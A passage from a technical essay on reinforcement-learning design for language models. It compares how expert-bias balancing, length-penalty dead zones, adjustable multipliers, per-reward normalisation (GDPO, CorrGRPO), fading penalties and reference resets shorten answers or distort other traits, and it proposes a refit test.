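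The researchers, most of them at DeepSeek, compared this method with an auxiliary loss. In the table, imbalance is how far the busiest expert's load exceeded an equal share, averaged over layers.

| Model size | Method | Perplexity | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Auxiliary loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion parameters | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion parameters | Auxiliary loss | 7.97 | 52% |
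| 3 billion parameters | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

The method greatly improved balance but lowered perplexity by less than 1 percent. Several large models have since adopted it, including those described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). All three also keep an auxiliary loss that balances the experts within each sequence, so none has removed the penalty completely.

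A bias that moves in fixed steps can't settle on its ideal value, so Trinity Large uses smaller steps when the imbalance is small.

The split is also less complete over a whole training run than for a single token. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) notes that, without an auxiliary loss, the router learns only from the selected experts. The bias therefore affects which scores training updates, and through them the later weights.

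A similar design for policies would use length to choose which sampled answers enter an update, and correctness alone to compute their advantages. But if training raises the probability of short correct answers and leaves out long ones, the long ones must lose probability. This differs from expert selection, where an expert can have a high score without being selected.

### Dead zones

A dead zone is a range in which a penalty costs nothing. SCAD, the nonconvex alternative to the lasso, has one for large coefficients. A length penalty can have one for short answers:

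penalty = λ × max(0, length − threshold)

At the exact optimum, this penalty does not change the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers below the threshold. With a threshold of 4,000 tokens, a plain 20-token answer and a hedged 40-token answer keep their relative probabilities, whereas a linear penalty would favour the plain one. If all the answers in a GRPO group are below the threshold, the penalty also has no effect on the update.

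A length penalty can shorten reasoning that is already below its threshold. In the experiment on long documents described earlier, the penalty began at 8,000 tokens, yet median reasoning length fell to about 4,000. One possible reason is a general habit of stopping early. Another is that a model can't control its length exactly. If its answers to a prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1,200 tokens, their average has to be about 6,000 for 95 percent of them to stay below 8,000.

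GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can give even a tiny penalty a full-sized effect. This division also makes the edge of a dead zone abrupt. If only one of four correct answers exceeds the length threshold, its advantage is the same whether it is over by 10 tokens or 1,000. A gentle slope above the threshold therefore helps only if the code omits the division or computes the penalty separately.

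A dead zone can also have an upper limit. Kang and colleagues add one to the minimum entropy described earlier, and their method leaves the update unchanged when entropy is between the two limits. This avoids the constant pull of an entropy bonus, but requires choosing both limits.

### Constraints with an adjusted multiplier

A developer who cares about a particular length can set a limit instead of a price. The task is then to maximise reward while keeping average length at or below a limit L. A common method treats λ as a multiplier and adjusts it during training:

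new λ = max(0, old λ + step × (average length − L))

The price rises while answers are too long and falls to zero if they stay short enough.

When the constraint binds, meaning that the unpenalised policy would exceed the limit, the optimum is the same as with a fixed penalty of the right strength. To see why, suppose that a penalty of λ produces the best policy, with reward R and average length exactly L. Any other policy, with reward R′ and length L′, must then satisfy

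R′ − λL′ ≤ R − λL

If L′ is no greater than L, then R′ is no greater than R. No policy within the limit does better, so the penalised policy also solves the constrained problem. The argument also holds if R includes a KL penalty. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* likewise treats a policy with a limit on KL as one of the familiar reweighted policies, identified by its multiplier.

Suppose two answers have 100 and 300 tokens, earn the same reward and are equally likely under the reference policy. The longer one contains a caveat. To keep the average length within 150 tokens, the policy must give the shorter answer at least 75 percent of the time. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the constraint's multiplier settles at about 0.00055 per token, and a fixed length penalty of λ = 0.00055 per token gives the same policy. In both cases, the caveat appears half as often as under the reference policy.

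A constraint on answer length removes the distortion only when it is slack, because its multiplier λ is then zero, whereas a fixed penalty would keep shortening the answers. A limit on the average length over all prompts has a single multiplier, so if long answers to difficult questions push the average over the limit, short answers to easy questions incur the same penalty per token. Separate limits for different kinds of prompt would let some of those limits be slack.

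The more reliable advantage is that λ adapts to the scale of the rest of the objective. If β doubles to 0.2 in the example, a fixed λ of 0.00055 lets the average length rise to about 173 tokens. An adjusted multiplier would also double, keeping the average length at 150.

Adjusting the multiplier can make training unstable. Kang and colleagues raise this objection to soft actor-critic, a robot control method that uses an adjustable multiplier to enforce a minimum entropy. They build the minimum into the model's output layer instead, which removes the entropy term from the objective. This improved soft actor-critic's performance by more than 25 percent on difficult simulated control tasks. A binding minimum still excludes lower-entropy policies, whether a multiplier or the output layer enforces it. Because the minimum restricts the policy equally in both cases, the gain probably comes from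 easier training or from how the new layer distributes the entropy.

### Normalising each reward separately

Training often combines several rewards, such as correctness, length and format. Standard GRPO adds them up before it divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can give the same advantage to answers that earned different rewards. In a group of two answers with two pass-or-fail rewards, the better answer has an advantage of 0.71 whether it wins on both rewards or wins on one and ties on the other. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, which gives 0.71 for one win and 1.41 for two, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch.

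In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to call software tools, with five runs per method. Average accuracy was 30.2 percent with GRPO and 32.8 percent with GDPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation gave 29.3 percent, and none of those outputs had the correct format.

For mathematics, the reward was 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's results on AIME 2024.

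| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Separate normalisation reduced the loss of accuracy, but only the version that made the length reward depend on correctness improved on the original model. Changing the reward weights had much less effect. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the ordinary length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it rose clearly only at 0.25.

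A worked example shows why the condition matters. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains 7 correct ones within the limit, 1 correct one over it and 8 wrong ones within it. Before GDPO's final rescaling, which leaves the signs unchanged, the advantages are:

| Answer | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO, length point only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 1.13 | 1.26 | 2.13 |
| Correct, over the limit | −0.88 | −2.87 | 0.12 |
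| Wrong, within the limit | −0.88 | −0.74 | −1.88 |

GDPO penalizes the long correct answer much more heavily than GRPO does. Only one answer in the group breaks the limit, so the length reward has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it makes the penalty for that one violation very large. The condition avoids this because wrong answers no longer earn the length point. Peng and colleagues compute a separate length advantage among only the correct answers for a similar purpose.

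Dividing by the standard deviation causes other problems. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that it amplifies noise in the update when rewards barely differ, and GDPO divides once for every reward. The division can also change where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that, in one case with a diversity bonus, the division lowers the best answer's final probability from 0.875 to 0.686. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695.

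*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards still interfere with one another. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, aim to keep the weights the developer chose. They leave the sum of the rewards unchanged and change only the divisor, using the correlations between rewards instead of their variances. Their method had the highest average across four coding benchmarks at all four model sizes, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. GDPO's average was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at three of the sizes.

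These results are evidence against GDPO as a general improvement. But CorrGRPO divides every advantage in a group by the same number, so it can't turn a negative advantage into a positive one. A length reward that makes correct answers less likely under GRPO would do so under CorrGRPO too.

### Fading the penalty or resetting the reference

Lowering a length coefficient to zero late in training resembles the lasso refit, except that nothing holds the selection fixed. If a KL penalty remains and training continues to the optimum, the policy becomes the one it would have been without the length penalty, so both the shortening and the side effects disappear. If there is no KL penalty and every answer in every group is correct, all advantages are zero and the policy stays the same.

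Fading helps only between these extremes, when something restores the untargeted trait but leaves the targeted property alone. For example, a correctness reward can restore lost accuracy, but it would have little direct effect on overconfident wording because it scores a plain correct answer and a hedged one equally.

Beam makes better use of fading. It keeps the biases' update rate constant during a warm-up period and then lowers it to zero along a cosine curve. This freezes the biases at their last values instead of removing them, while the experts and the router continue to train. The method is therefore closer to the lasso refit than fading a length penalty is, although the auxiliary loss within sequences remains. The reported result is much more stable routing.

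With a KL penalty, a developer can also reset the reference policy to the current one. Each reset followed by training to the optimum multiplies every answer's probability by another factor of exp(r/β), before rescaling. After k rounds the result is

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp( k × r(y) / β )

which is the same as dividing β by k. In the example of an even reference and a 60/40 preference, one round with β = 1 gives a 60/40 split, and ten rounds give 98/2. Resetting removes the pull towards the original model but makes the policy sharper.

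The moving reference of Zhang and Ba is a gradual version of this. In their simplified model of training, a penalty with a moving reference slows the policy's movement under a steady push from the reward but never stops it. The moving reference and their new KL calculation together raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8 to 53.9 percent. The moving reference also increased the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct, so there was no sign of a harmful loss of variety.

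### A refit test for policies

The following adaptation of the refit test is a proposal. It asks whether a side effect disappears when the penalty is gone but its intended effect remains. For a length penalty, the steps would be:

1. Copy the penalised policy and continue training it with λ = 0.
2. Sample more answers than each update needs, and discard some at random until the lengths of the rest match those of the penalised policy. Compute each answer's advantage only against answers of similar length.
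3. Continue training a second copy for the same number of steps with the penalty on and no filter.
4. Measure length, accuracy, confidence and other traits on new, unfiltered answers from both copies, and repeat the test with several random seeds.

The second copy is necessary because further training changes a policy even if the penalty stays the same. Sinha and colleagues, for example, found that maximising average reward can by itself make the probabilities of equally good answers diverge. Only a difference between the two copies is evidence about the penalty. The test also fails if the first copy's unfiltered answers become longer, because this means the filter did not hold the targeted property fixed.

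Applied to the overconfidence experiment, the test would show whether accuracy on trivia questions can recover while answers stay as short as the penalty made them. If it did, the penalty would have reduced accuracy more than was necessary to shorten the answers.

A failure to recover would be harder to interpret. The reward may not score the trait, the better answers may have become too rare to sample, or short answers may be less accurate. Keeping a KL penalty in both copies helps with the first problem, because it pulls every trait somewhat towards the reference policy. To distinguish the other two, the developer could train the original model from the start with the length filter and no length penalty. If that model were more accurate at the same length, the penalised training would have done damage that later training could not undo. A partial recovery would not be surprising, because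 rescaling the magnitudes alone in sparse autoencoders recovered only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage.

The table shows how each design affects the four routes of distortion from the first section.

| Design | Correlation with the targeted property | Dependence on length or reward scale | Errors in the KL code | One parameter with two jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, then supervised training | Remains, through the selected examples | Reward scale no longer matters | Avoided, as there is no KL estimate | Remains, since n sets both distance and sharpness |
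| Bias on the choice of expert | Remains indirectly, through which experts learn | Step size must suit the scores | Not relevant | Removed for each token, but not over a whole run |
| Dead zone | Removed below the threshold in theory, less so in practice | Remains above the threshold | No effect | Partly removed, with separate threshold and slope |
| Constraint | Remains when the constraint binds | Multiplier adapts to the scale | No effect | Remains when the constraint binds |
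| Separate normalisation | Remains | Removes differences in scale, but magnifies rare violations | No effect | No effect |
| Fading the penalty | Removed only if something restores the trait | Ends with the penalty | Ends if the KL penalty fades | Removed only if the selection persists |
| Resetting the reference | Remains | Each reset acts like a lower β | Smaller for K3, as the policies stay closer | Remains, and sharpness grows |
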